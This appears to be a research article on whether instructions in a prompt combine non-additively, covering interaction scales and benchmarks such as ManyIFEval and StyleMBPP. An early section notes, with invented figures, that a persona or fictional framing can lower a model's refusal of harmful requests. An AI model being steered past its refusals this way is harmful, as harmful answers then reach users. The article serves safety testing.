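# Evidence that combined instructions change language model safety behavior non-additively

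## What it would mean for the effects of instructions to add up

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. In most products, the user supplies only part of the text the model replies to. The operator, which is the business or developer that runs the product, also supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. The operator of a help desk might require the model to reply in English, stay under a hundred words, use a cheerful persona called Max and give no investment advice. Each of those four requirements is one instruction (some researchers say "constraint"), and the user can add more.

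Some instructions affect safety. Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and operators add their own rules. Researchers measure the refusal rate, which is the share of a set of requests that the model declines. When the requests are harmful, a lower refusal rate means more harmful answers. The rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. A model may refuse a harmful request sent on its own but answer it when the prompt gives the model a persona or uses a framing, such as presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

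Testers would like to examine instructions one at a time, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten instructions, each present or absent, make 1,024 different prompts. Testing them separately is enough if their effects add up, so that the separate measurements predict what the combination will do. But "add up" can be defined in several ways that give different predictions from the same measurements, and an apparent interaction under one definition can vanish under another.

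### Rates alone and rates in a stack

The simplest behavior to consider is following an instruction at all. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) give each answer a 1 for every instruction the model followed and a 0 for every one it missed. Marks like these yield three rates. An instruction's isolated rate is how often the model follows it when the prompt contains no other instruction. Its in-stack rate is how often the model follows it when others accompany it. The joint success rate is how often the model follows every instruction in the prompt at once. This rate is the product of the marks within each answer, which is 0 if the model missed any instruction, averaged over all answers.

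The joint success rate, meaning how often a model follows every instruction in a prompt, falls as instructions are added even when they don't affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the joint success rate is the product of the separate rates (the product rule), so the chance that the model follows all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A chart of joint success against the number of instructions would show a large drop, from 95% to 60%, even though the instructions had not interacted.

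A measured joint rate other than 60% could have two quite different causes, which people often confuse.

The joint rate can differ from the 60% expected if failures were independent for two reasons. One is that the instructions interfere with each other, so the model follows them less often together than alone. For example, it follows the word limit 95% of the time when that is the only instruction and 80% of the time when the others are present. The other is that failures within one answer are correlated, even though the model still follows each instruction 95% of the time. If some requests are harder than others, misses will cluster in the answers to those requests, leaving more of the other answers with none and raising the joint rate above 60%. In the extreme case where all ten misses always occur in the same answers, the joint rate reaches 95%. If no answer ever contains more than one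 miss, half of all answers contain a miss and the joint rate is 50%.

So correlation alone can put the joint rate of this stack anywhere between 50% and 95%, even if the separate rates stay the same. If the measured joint rate were 45%, the model must have followed at least one instruction less often in the stack than alone. A rate within the range, such as 55%, could occur with or without such a drop, so detecting one requires comparing how often the model follows each instruction alone and in the stack.

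Harada and colleagues compute the product twice, once from each instruction's rate in isolation and once from its rate in the stack. The in-stack product already includes any fall in the separate rates, so apart from sampling error, it differs from the true joint rate only when failures are correlated. The isolated product can differ because the separate rates fall, because failures are correlated, or both. The gap between the two products therefore measures how much the fall in separate rates lowers the predicted joint rate.

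### Three predictions from the same measurements

Refusal is a different kind of outcome because there is one behavior to count, and the instructions raise or lower its rate. Statisticians have long said that factors interact when their separate effects do not combine additively (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007, *Interpretation of interaction*). A factorial experiment can detect interaction by testing every combination of the factors' settings. For two instructions, that means four prompts: neither instruction, each alone, and both. An experimenter who tests only neither and both can measure the instructions' combined effect but can't tell whether they interact.

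In an invented example with four such prompts, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at baseline, 90% with a persona, and 85% with a framing. If the persona and the framing do not interact, what percentage should it refuse with both?

If the effects add in percentage points, the persona lowers the rate by 5 points and the framing by 10, so the predicted rate after the combined 15-point drop is 80%.

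Adding effects in log-odds requires converting each refusal rate p to odds, p/(1−p), the ratio of refusals to non-refusals. The baseline refusal rate of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. The persona alone lowers the odds to 9 to 1, which is 0.474 times the baseline, and the framing alone lowers them to about 5.7 to 1, which is 0.298 times the baseline. If each instruction multiplies the odds by the same factor in combination as it does alone, the combined odds are 19 × 0.474 × 0.298, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a refusal rate of 73%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: the log-odds start at 2.94, the persona subtracts 0.75, and the framing subtracts 1.21, leaving 0.99.

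The product rule applies to joint success rates. In a similar rule for a single behavior, each instruction multiplies the behavior's rate by a constant factor. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the formulas for all three scales for medical trials with a yes-or-no outcome. A drawback of applying the multiplicative rule to refusals is that the prediction depends on which outcome the researcher counts.

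| Assumption about the two instructions | Calculation | Predicted refusal rate with both |
|---|---|---|
| They subtract points | 95 − 5 − 10 | 80% |
| They multiply the refusal rate | 95 × (90/95) × (85/95) | 80.5% |
| They multiply the rate of non-refusal | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30% not refused | 70% |
| They shift the log-odds | 2.94 − 0.75 − 1.21 = 0.99 | 73% |

Log-odds do not have this problem, since swapping refusals for non-refusals only changes the sign.

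If the experimenter now runs the fourth prompt and observes 73%, there is an interaction of 7 points on the percentage scale and none on the log-odds scale. If the observed rate is 40%, the two instructions interact on both scales, because the rate is 40 points below the percentage-scale prediction and 33 points below the log-odds prediction. A report that "the combination was worse than the sum of its parts" would cover both cases, even though the interaction in the first case appears on only one scale.

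### Why the scales disagree, and which one to use

The disagreement arises because log-odds are a curved function of the refusal rate, stretched out near 0% and 100%. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the effect of such a curve with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, because travel time is a curved function of speed. Similarly, the invented persona always lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.75, but the change in the refusal rate depends on where it starts. The rate falls by 5 percentage points from 95%, and by 12 points from 85%, the rate with the framing already applied.

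Real data can show interactions of opposite sign on the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) open *A Tutorial on Interaction* with figures on lung cancer, in which the risk per 10,000 people is 11 for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 95 for smoking alone, 67 for asbestos alone and 450 for both. Addition predicts 151 for the last group and multiplication about 579, so the actual risk is about three times what addition predicts and about a fifth lower than multiplication predicts. They also show that if both factors have an effect and there is no interaction on one of these scales, there must be one on the other. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore establishes little more than that both factors have an effect.

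The choice of scale should depend on the purpose. An operator who wants to know how many harmful answers will reach users should use percentage points. If the refusal rate is 73% instead of 80%, seven more of every hundred harmful requests get through, even if the effects add up in log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument for public health, where using a scale based on ratios can lead to giving a scarce treatment to the wrong patients.

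Whether two instructions act on each other inside the model is a different question. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, a paper about human memory experiments, argued that a response probability matters only for what it reveals about some underlying quantity, and that any conclusion about interaction depends on stating how the two are related. For a model, the underlying quantity would be something like the strength of its tendency to refuse. Log-odds are a reasonable guess at the link, though only a guess. Adding effects in log-odds cannot yield an impossible rate, whereas adding them in percentage points predicts a refusal rate of −15% for two instructions that each cut refusals from 95% to 40%. VanderWeele and Knol advise reporting both kinds of measure almost always, which seems right for refusals because a departure from additivity on both scales is much harder to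 explain away than a departure on one.

The choice of scale may matter more for safety measurements than for others. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes, and measures with a floor or a ceiling, among the cases where interactions can appear or disappear with the scale. A refusal rate summarizes yes-or-no outcomes and has both a floor and a ceiling, and a well-trained model's rate on plainly harmful requests is close to the ceiling. Suppose that a persona alone leaves refusals at 99% and a framing alone at 98%. If their effects add in log-odds, both together will bring refusals down to 83% from a true baseline of 99.9%, but only to 96% from a true baseline of 99.5%. A test with a hundred requests will often show a hundred refusals at either baseline, and because the log-odds of 100% are infinite, that result gives no prediction. Two instructions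 that look harmless alone and damaging together may therefore have effects that simply add in log-odds, with each separate effect too small for the test to detect.

Chance can also produce an apparent interaction. An interaction is a difference between differences, so its estimate includes the sampling error of all four rates. With a separate hundred requests for each of the four prompts in the example, the interaction of −7 points has a standard error of nearly 7 points, too large to distinguish it from zero. A thousand requests per prompt would reduce the error to about 2 points. The 40% result would be detectable even with a hundred requests per prompt. Walter and Belo note that factorial trials in medicine often have too few patients to detect interactions.

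### Interactions that survive any change of scale

The choice of scale makes no difference for one kind of interaction, the crossover, in which an instruction's effect changes direction when another instruction is present. Suppose the persona in the invented example still lowered refusals from 95% to 90% on its own, but raised them from 85% to 89% when the framing was present. The persona's effect would be negative in the first case and positive in the second on percentage points, log-odds or any other scale that preserves the order of the rates, so no single fixed effect could account for both.

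Wagenmakers and colleagues, following Loftus, call such interactions nonremovable. All others are removable, meaning that some monotonic change of scale would make them disappear. The observed 40% reflects a technically removable interaction, because the four rates would be perfectly additive on a scale where the step from 95% to 90% is as long as the step from 85% to 40%. But there would be no other reason to use that scale. Berrington de González and Cox warn against adopting a scale that is hard to interpret just to make effects additive. They warn equally against accepting only reversals as evidence, which would overlook large, important interactions. Their example of a true reversal is a type of hormone-replacement therapy that was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. They describe such cases as relatively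 rare.

Genetics offers one measurement of how often reported interactions depend on the scale used for the outcome. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores for 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 46% lost their significance on some rescaled version of the trait, and 23% did so after a simple log transformation. Those traits are continuous quantities such as height, so the percentages do not carry over to refusal rates. But the interactions that vanished had all passed a significance test, so passing one does not rule out that an interaction depends on the scale.

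### Interaction order

The interaction order of a behavior is the largest number of instructions that must be considered together to explain it. The order is one if each instruction has its own fixed effect and the effects add. It is two if the single effects and the effects particular to each pair are enough to predict the behavior under every larger stack of instructions. An order of three requires a trio whose behavior is not fully explained by its single and pair effects.

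That last condition is easy to overlook, because the result for three factors together can be far from the simple prediction even when there is no effect beyond those of the pairs. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of oral cancer in Indian men, with smoking, chewing tobacco and alcohol as risk factors. Multiplying the separate odds ratios (the factor by which each habit multiplies the odds of disease) predicts 58 for men with all three habits, but the observed figure was 16. They trace most of the shortfall to smoking and chewing, whose joint odds ratio was 8.5 where multiplication predicts 22.7. Correcting the prediction of 58 for the interactions within all three pairs lowers it to about 17, so the pairs explain nearly all of what looked like a three-way effect.

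The interaction order also depends on the scale. The invented model that refused 73% of requests has an interaction order of two in percentage points and one in log-odds. The order determines how much testing is enough. If only pairs of instructions interact, testing all pairs is sufficient. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) states the general form of this principle for failures in ordinary software.

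## Ten compatible instructions: the ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP experiments

Interaction is easiest to test with ordinary instructions, such as word limits and formatting rules, because a program can check whether a model followed each one. In September 2025, Harada and colleagues released two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) for this purpose, ManyIFEval for writing and StyleMBPP for computer code, and ran them on ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Those models are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* describes another benchmark that varies the number of simultaneous constraints. The older experiments remain useful because they measured how often models followed each instruction alone, each instruction when combined with others, and all the combined instructions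 at once.

### How the benchmarks work

ManyIFEval has 216 writing tasks from an earlier benchmark called IFEval. Each task comes in ten versions, with one to ten instructions, which makes 2,160 prompts. In IFEval itself, prompts with more instructions also have different tasks, so a lower score on those prompts could mean that the tasks are harder.

In one prompt, the model must write a blog post about sleeping well. The post must have exactly two bullet points, at least 400 words, at least six uses of the letter m and at least two placeholders in square brackets, and avoid the words "reason" and "review". GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote a post with at least four bullet points.

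StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules to each of 500 short Python problems. The six rules require the code to include the notice for the open-source MIT License, indent by two spaces, describe what each function does, avoid certain forms of comparison, keep every line within 79 characters and use variable names of at least three characters.

No prompt contains contradictory instructions. For ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues dropped instructions that are hard to combine with others, such as a required output language. They then listed the conflicts among the remaining fifteen, such as all capitals and all lowercase, and used a program to assemble only lists that a single answer can satisfy. So an impossible request can't explain a failure, although compatible instructions can still be harder to follow together than separately.

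Checking answers with programs instead of a model gave much lower pass rates. On ManyIFEval, GPT-4o passed 82% of answers to prompts with five instructions and 66% of those with ten, while the programs passed 57% and 21%. A study that relied on GPT-4o's judgment would have detected less than half of the decline.

### Multiplying isolated rates and multiplying in-stack rates

Every model's joint success rate on ManyIFEval was far lower with ten instructions than with one. GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time and all ten 21% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting had the best result with ten instructions, 78%. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

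To test whether multiplication explains the decline, Harada and colleagues compared how often six models followed all the instructions in a prompt with two products. The first multiplied the rates at which a model followed each instruction given alone. The second multiplied the rates at which it followed each instruction in prompts with the same number of instructions. They fitted their estimators on about half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, which had different writing tasks.

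With ten instructions, the isolated product differed from the joint success rate by 34 percentage points on average, and the in-stack product differed by 2 points. With five instructions, the differences were 21 and 4 points, respectively.

These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the isolated product was too high or too low, but it must have been mostly too high. The six models' joint rates at ten instructions average only 0.19, and a product of rates cannot be negative, so underestimating every model's rate would give an average error of at most about 0.19.

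A rougher calculation, done separately for each model, gives a result in the same direction. The table shows each model's average rate raised to the tenth power, first for instructions given alone and then for instructions given among ten.

| Model | Average rate alone | Tenth power | Average rate among ten | Tenth power | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
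| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 66% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 39% | 74% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 14% | 72% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 11% | 55% | 0.3% | 0% |

Multiplying ten rates together turns a modest fall in the rate of following each instruction into a large fall in the rate of following all ten. If each rate drops from 95% to 85%, the product drops from 60% to 20%.

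The in-stack product was accurate, which means that failures within one answer were close to independent. But testers can't use it to avoid running long prompts, because calculating it requires the results of those prompts.

The size of the isolated product's error is less certain than its direction. The gaps in the table average 22 points, not 34. Averages are a crude substitute for each instruction's own rate, and the averages being compared cover different mixtures of instructions. GPT-4o's isolated rates on the fifteen instructions average 90%, below the 94% it scored across the one-instruction prompts, so the easier instructions must have been more common in those prompts. If ten instructions are drawn evenly from the fifteen, GPT-4o's isolated rates multiply to roughly a third, which is much closer to the measured 21% but still above it. The isolated rates are also imprecise if they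 come from the 216 one-instruction prompts, because each instruction would have only about fourteen prompts, and half as many for fitting the estimators.

Comparing models avoids some of this problem because they all received the same prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B each followed 95% of single instructions. With ten instructions, Claude followed an average of 93% and Qwen 75%, and their joint rates were 48% and 2%. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed 96% and 95% of single instructions, but their joint rates at ten were 19% and 38%. This suggests that combining instructions interfered more with compliance in the weaker model of each pair, unless that model happened to be bad at instructions that were rare in the one-instruction prompts.

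### The line-length rule

StyleMBPP gives a cleaner comparison at six instructions, because every six-instruction prompt contains the same six. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines within 79 characters 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% of the time when the other five were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. A model can't follow all six instructions more often than it follows any one of them, so this rule alone limited the two models' joint success rates to 20% and 2%. The measured joint rates were 13% and 1%.

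GPT-4o had no such collapse. Its isolated rates were 100% on three of the six rules and 99.2%, 86.8% and 79.4% on the others. Their product is 68%, the same as its measured joint rate. Multiplication therefore predicts its decline from 93% at one instruction to 68% at six. The isolated product's average error at six instructions, 0.31, combines a near-perfect prediction for GPT-4o with very large errors for Claude and Gemini.

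Harada and colleagues attribute the gap between these models to certain instructions becoming harder as the number of instructions rises. A conflict between the line-length limit and one other instruction, plausibly the license notice, could also explain it. In its usual layout, the MIT License has one line of 78 characters, which grows to 80 when a # and a space are added to make it a Python comment. A model that reproduces the notice this way without rewrapping the line exceeds the limit by one character.

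This idea can be tested on shorter lists. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet always fails when a prompt contains both the line limit and the license notice, and otherwise follows each rule 96% of the time, its average on single rules. If every combination of the six rules is equally likely, the chance that a list contains that pair is 1/15 for two rules, 1/5 for three, 2/5 for four, 2/3 for five and 1 for six. The predicted rates of following every rule in the list are then 86%, 71%, 51%, 27% and 0%. The measured rates were 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%.

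That is a close match for one pair of rules out of fifteen. But a conflict between the line limit and any other single rule would give the same numbers, and a gradual decline as the list grows might come close, so the match doesn't identify the license notice as the cause. Testing a prompt with only the line limit and the license notice would show whether the problem is that pair or the length of the list. The share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed relatively stable as Harada and colleagues added rules, so the models' programming did not break down in general.

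### Predicting joint success from the number of instructions

Since testing every combination is impractical, Harada and colleagues also tried to predict the joint success rate from the number of instructions alone. For each language model, they fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds of following every instruction equal a starting value plus the same amount for each instruction.

On held-out prompts, the regression's error in predicting ManyIFEval's joint rate was 0.04 at five instructions and 0.02 at ten. For StyleMBPP, the error was 0.06 at three instructions and 0.05 at six. Adding the identities of the instructions to the regression reduced these errors by at most 0.02. With GPT-4o, about 500 prompts were enough to fit a stable regression for ManyIFEval and about 300 for StyleMBPP.

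Harada and colleagues describe this as prediction for unseen combinations, with errors of around 10%, but that is accurate only for some numbers of instructions. They ensured that the fitting and testing prompts shared no five-instruction combinations in ManyIFEval and no three-instruction combinations in StyleMBPP. StyleMBPP has only one six-instruction combination, so the fitting and testing prompts both include it. The errors are also for rates averaged over many prompts, which can hide a combination that a model nearly always fails. We also can't tell from a good fit how many instructions interact at a time.

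Predicting longer lists than any used in the fitting was harder. These are the errors at ten instructions in ManyIFEval:

| Longest list used in fitting | Average error at ten instructions |
|---|---|
| 5 instructions | 0.15 |
| 7 instructions | 0.09 |
| 9 instructions | 0.03 |

An error of 0.15 is large when the rates average 0.19. Predicting zero for every model would have given an error of 0.19, so fitting on lists of up to five instructions improved the predictions only a little. The last error, 0.03, is small, but reusing each model's joint rate at nine instructions would have given an error of only about 0.05.

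For StyleMBPP, a regression fitted on up to three instructions missed the rate at six by 0.14 on average, no better than predicting zero. Fitting on up to five reduced the error to 0.09. Two instructions that work badly together would cause this kind of error, because short lists rarely include both and the full list always does.

### A steep decline with little or no interference

*Vibe Checker* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) reported a similar decline in newer models. Its benchmark, later renamed SWE-IF, adds up to five coding instructions to each of 1,140 everyday programming problems and 1,055 programming-contest problems. The instructions come from a list of thirty and cover things such as line length, documentation format and the number of branches in a function. A language model selected instructions that were relevant to each problem and compatible with each other, and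 programs checked whether the answers followed them.

On the everyday problems, Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction 89% of the time and all five 47% of the time. No other model among the 31 tested followed all five more often when the instructions came in one prompt. Zhong and colleagues attribute the decline to the success rates for each instruction multiplying together, since even the best models follow a single instruction less than 90% of the time.

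If the rate of following all the instructions together falls only because the rates for individual instructions multiply, the instructions are not interfering with each other. Any interference would have to show in the individual rates, which Zhong and colleagues also report.

On the contest problems, those rates support their explanation. GPT-5 followed 82.2% of instructions when it received one and 82.8% when it received five, yet its joint rate halved, from 82% to 41%. Raising the single-instruction rate to the fifth power predicts a joint rate of 37%. All seven leading models that Zhong and colleagues feature had joint rates on these problems between 2 and 6 points above the rates predicted this way. Failures that cluster in the same answers would produce such an excess.

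On the everyday problems, all seven models fell short of the prediction by 3 to 14 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had the largest shortfall, and its average rate fell from 85% with one instruction to 79% with five. Multiplication accounts for most, but not all, of the model's decline.

The order of the instructions explains much of the remainder. With five instructions in the prompt, Kimi K2 followed the first 83% of the time and each of the other four between 77% and 79%. If the single-instruction prompts used the first instruction on each list, as the design suggests, then adding four more lowered compliance with that instruction by less than two percentage points. The later instructions should not have been much harder in themselves, because Zhong and colleagues shuffled the thirty instructions before the selection. They found the same advantage for the first position when they averaged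 over all models. When they gave the instructions one at a time and asked the model to revise its code after each, the last instruction had the advantage.

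## Fifteen models and up to twelve constraints: accumulation or interference

A model might fail to follow a long list of instructions because each one carries its own risk of failure, or because the instructions interfere with each other. Vasileva tried to separate these explanations with Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026), a benchmark that gives 15 models up to twelve constraints at a time. She concludes that failures accumulate almost independently, without interference between particular constraints. The data support the weaker claim that failures within one answer are only weakly correlated. Each constraint also fails more often as others are added, which can't be explained by multiplying the rates measured for each constraint alone.

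### From one constraint to twelve

The benchmark has 36 types of constraint. Some govern the form of the text, for example by requiring an exact number of words or sentences. Others require or forbid particular words, specify the order of the sentences, or require a table or a solved puzzle. A typical prompt calls for a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter e, using only words of one to eight characters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

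A program draws the constraint types at random, fills in their details from ranges that are the same for every list length, and shuffles the order. Other programs grade the answers. Each model received about 4,100 prompts whose constraints could all be met in a single answer.

When a prompt contains k constraints, the average rate at which the models follow each one is close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

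Models follow a single constraint about 72% of the time, and each further constraint multiplies the average success rate per constraint by 0.922. Vasileva fitted this curve to lists of one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. With eight constraints, the average rate is 41%. The rate of following every constraint at once falls much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

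GPT-5.5's joint rate first drops below 50% at seven constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus's at six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at four. The other twelve models drop below 50% at three or fewer, and Kimi K2.6 fails more than half of the prompts with only one constraint.

Success rates also fall at different speeds for different types of constraint. With each constraint added to the list, structural constraints lose about 7.3% of the success rate they have alone, and constraints on words and letters lose 3.6%. Models still obey a ban on a particular word 87% of the time in lists of eight or more constraints. Vasileva suggests that success rates fall fastest for constraints a model has to keep track of while writing. In support, she finds a faster decline for constraints that models often narrowly miss. The ban on a letter doesn't fit this explanation well, because models often narrowly miss it, yet in long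 lists it keeps 95% of the success rate it has alone.

Some of the decline came from limits on output length rather than from difficulty following constraints. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), and models that reason at length could use these up before finishing an answer. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, changing the output limit alone raised the share of its average rate that it kept with each added constraint from 73% to 88%.

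### Correlated failures and interference

To look for interference, Vasileva calculated φ for 601 pairs of constraints. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. If a model follows two constraints at rates p and q, and follows both in a share b of its answers, then

φ = (b − pq) / √(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

A φ of 0 means that the outcomes are uncorrelated, and a φ of 1 means that the two constraints are always met or missed together. Two constraints that are each met in 41% of answers would both be met in 16.8% of answers if their failures were independent. A φ of 0.067 raises that to 18.4%.

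Vasileva calculated φ separately for each model, controlling for list length, and then took the median across models. The mean over all pairs was +0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. One of the highest values, 0.50, was for an exact sentence count paired with an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. Both depend on the number of sentences, so one miscount breaks both. Only one pair had a φ below −0.05. Vasileva infers that pairwise interference is negligible and that choosing compatible constraints won't prevent the collapse.

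This inference doesn't follow, because φ uses only prompts that contain both constraints, so it can't detect that one of them fails more often than it would without the other. A model might follow constraint A 90% of the time without constraint B and 45% of the time with it. B has then halved A's success rate, but φ is still zero if the extra failures are spread at random over the answers. The line-length rule in StyleMBPP could be a real case, if another rule causes it to fail. If a rule always fails when a certain other rule is present, its results don't vary across those prompts, so φ can't detect the effect.

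The smooth curve doesn't rule out pair conflicts either. Suppose that half of the 36 constraint types each always failed when either of two other types was present, that the other half each always failed when any of three others was present, and that nothing else affected the rates. Longer random lists would contain more of these conflicts. The average rate would fall from 72% for a single constraint to 41% at eight and 28% at twelve, close to the 41% and 29% that Vasileva measured. Real conflicts are surely more complicated, but pair interactions alone could produce almost the same curve. So could a general difficulty in following more constraints at once, without any conflicts between particular pairs.

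To distinguish accumulation from interference, one would compare how often models follow each constraint with and without each possible partner, in lists of the same length. Doing this efficiently requires long lists, because a given pair appears in less than 1% of random lists of four constraints and about 4% of random lists of eight.

Whatever the mechanism, the fall from 72% to 41% is an effect of context, since the same kind of constraint succeeds less often when the prompt contains seven others. "Accumulation" describes how the failures combine once the individual rates have fallen.

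### Why 41% to the eighth power is not 5.7%

The measured joint success rate is 5.7%, over seventy times what it would be if failures within an answer were independent. In that case, the joint rate would be the product of the in-stack rates, and 41% to the eighth power is about 0.08%.

Much of the discrepancy comes from pooling unequal models. If one model follows each constraint 80% of the time and another never follows any, their average rate is 40%, which gives 0.07% when raised to the eighth power. But the better model would follow all eight constraints 17% of the time, so the average for the two would be about 8%. Vasileva reports each model's average rate by list length, so the same calculation can be done for the real models.

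| Model | Average rate at eight constraints | Eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| Eleven other models | 12.1% to 45.9% | 0.2% or less |
| Average of all fifteen | 40.8% | 1.5% |

Calculating the products separately raises the prediction about twentyfold, to 1.5%. The measured rate is still nearly four times that.

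Differences in difficulty between constraints can't explain the rest if the lists are random. If a model always follows half of the constraint types and never follows the other half, the chance that it follows both constraints in a random pair is about one in four, which is 50% squared. The chance is slightly lower when a list can't contain the same type twice. Unequal constraints raise the joint rate only if the easy ones tend to appear in the same prompts. The benchmark's filter against incompatible combinations might cause this, though nobody has reported how large the effect is.

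Correlated failures raise the joint rate more than a φ of 0.067 suggests, because eight constraints contain 28 pairs. Suppose every pair has this correlation because some answers are better than others overall. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of such variation, the chance of following all eight constraints when each is followed 41% of the time rises from 0.08% to 0.5%. Applying the same correlation to each of the fifteen models raises their average joint rate from 1.5% to about 2.7%, which is still only about half of 5.7%.

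Constraint failures can be much more strongly correlated in a minority of models than the median indicates. The prompts told models to put their final answer between tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program graded the whole response, including any reasoning, and many constraints failed together. If Gemini's answers at eight constraints were all either perfect or complete failures, its joint rate would be 30% instead of almost zero, which alone would add two percentage points to the fifteen-model average. Refusals could have a similar effect, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined to attempt about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

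But failures seem to cluster even in models that used the tags reliably. GPT-5.5 was at or above 50% with six constraints, while raising its average rate of 85.8% to the sixth power gives only 40%. Claude 4.7 Opus was at or above 50% with five constraints, while the same calculation from its average rate gives 33%. Some prompts must be much easier for these models than others of the same length.

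Vasileva also gave three other models five tries at each prompt and counted a success if any answer satisfied every constraint. This raised the joint rate by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. So a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. It might be unable to follow one of the constraints, or unable to handle the combination, and the published averages don't show which.

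In Vasileva's own comparison, the joint rate is also higher than expected under independence, by about 4 points at eight constraints. The same comparison gives an excess of 26 points with a single constraint, where the two rates should be equal because there is nothing to multiply. This gap appears because the calculation uses each constraint's average rate over all list lengths, which is too low for short lists. That average is close to the actual rate at around eight constraints, so the 4-point excess is more believable.

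Raising each model's isolated single-constraint rate to the eighth power predicts an average joint rate of about 15%. This is higher than the measured 5.7%, whereas the in-stack product of 1.5% is too low. On these crude averages, the fall in individual rates lowers the predicted joint rate by a factor of ten, and the clustering of failures raises it by a factor of nearly four. Harada and colleagues' in-stack product was much closer to the joint rate, but they calculated it from the rates of the specific instructions in each prompt.

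The strength of the correlation also depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraints and 14 models, Vasileva reported a mean φ of 0.017 for text. The mean was 0.89 in a second task, where models had to select objects from images under several constraints. In that task, a model that misperceived a scene tended to fail all the constraints together.

### The combinations that the benchmark rejects

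A program checks every randomly drawn combination of constraints before it is given to a model and discards those that no answer could satisfy. It rejects about 32% of combinations at four constraints, 82% at eight and 98% at twelve. Some pairs always conflict, such as a ban on digits and a requirement to include several numbers. Others conflict only for certain values. For example, three paragraphs of at least two sentences each require at least six sentences, but an acrostic of a five-letter word with one sentence per letter allows only five.

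Of the about 1.25 billion ways to choose twelve types out of 36, only some 24 million pass this filter. Types that clash with many others must become rarer as lists grow, so the average at twelve constraints covers a different mixture of types from the average at four. Vasileva found no significant difference in single-constraint difficulty between list lengths (p = 0.96), which makes a large shift in average difficulty unlikely. That test doesn't measure whether easy constraints increasingly appear together.

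The results therefore cover only constraints that a program has already checked for compatibility. The near-zero correlations do not cover the pairs that the filter removed, and an operator who adds rules to a system prompt over several months has usually not checked them for compatibility.

Vasileva tested some impossible combinations separately. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models nearly always included the words and broke the ban. Adding two to six compatible constraints made little difference to which instruction models followed, at least for this pair. Models still included the required words in 82% to 89% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 4%.

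Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, at IBM, argue that conflicts milder than outright contradictions explain part of the decline on ordinary lists. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), they gave models two to ten instructions after removing outright contradictions. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of instructions in lists of two and 66% in lists of ten. They also gave each list a conflict score, based on how often the model failed at least one instruction when given only two from the list. The average score rose from 0.24 for lists of two to 2.03 for lists of ten.

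Most of that rise comes from the larger number of pairs. The score adds up the conflicts of all pairs and divides by the number of instructions, so it grows in proportion to the number of instructions minus one even if the pairs are no worse. Dividing the reported scores by this factor gives 0.24 at two instructions and 0.23 at ten. If these values are shares of responses, as their size suggests, they are also close to what independent failures would produce. A model that independently follows each of two instructions 88% of the time will miss at least one in 23% of answers. Elder and colleagues found that lists with higher scores had lower compliance, but two instructions that are hard individually also get a high score, even if they don't conflict.

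### Tens and hundreds of rules

Studies with longer lists of instructions report declines of very different shapes, partly because they use different measures. Some measure how often a model follows every instruction, a rate that falls as the list grows even if the instructions don't interact. Others measure the average share of instructions followed, which should stay flat unless the instructions interact or the task itself becomes harder.

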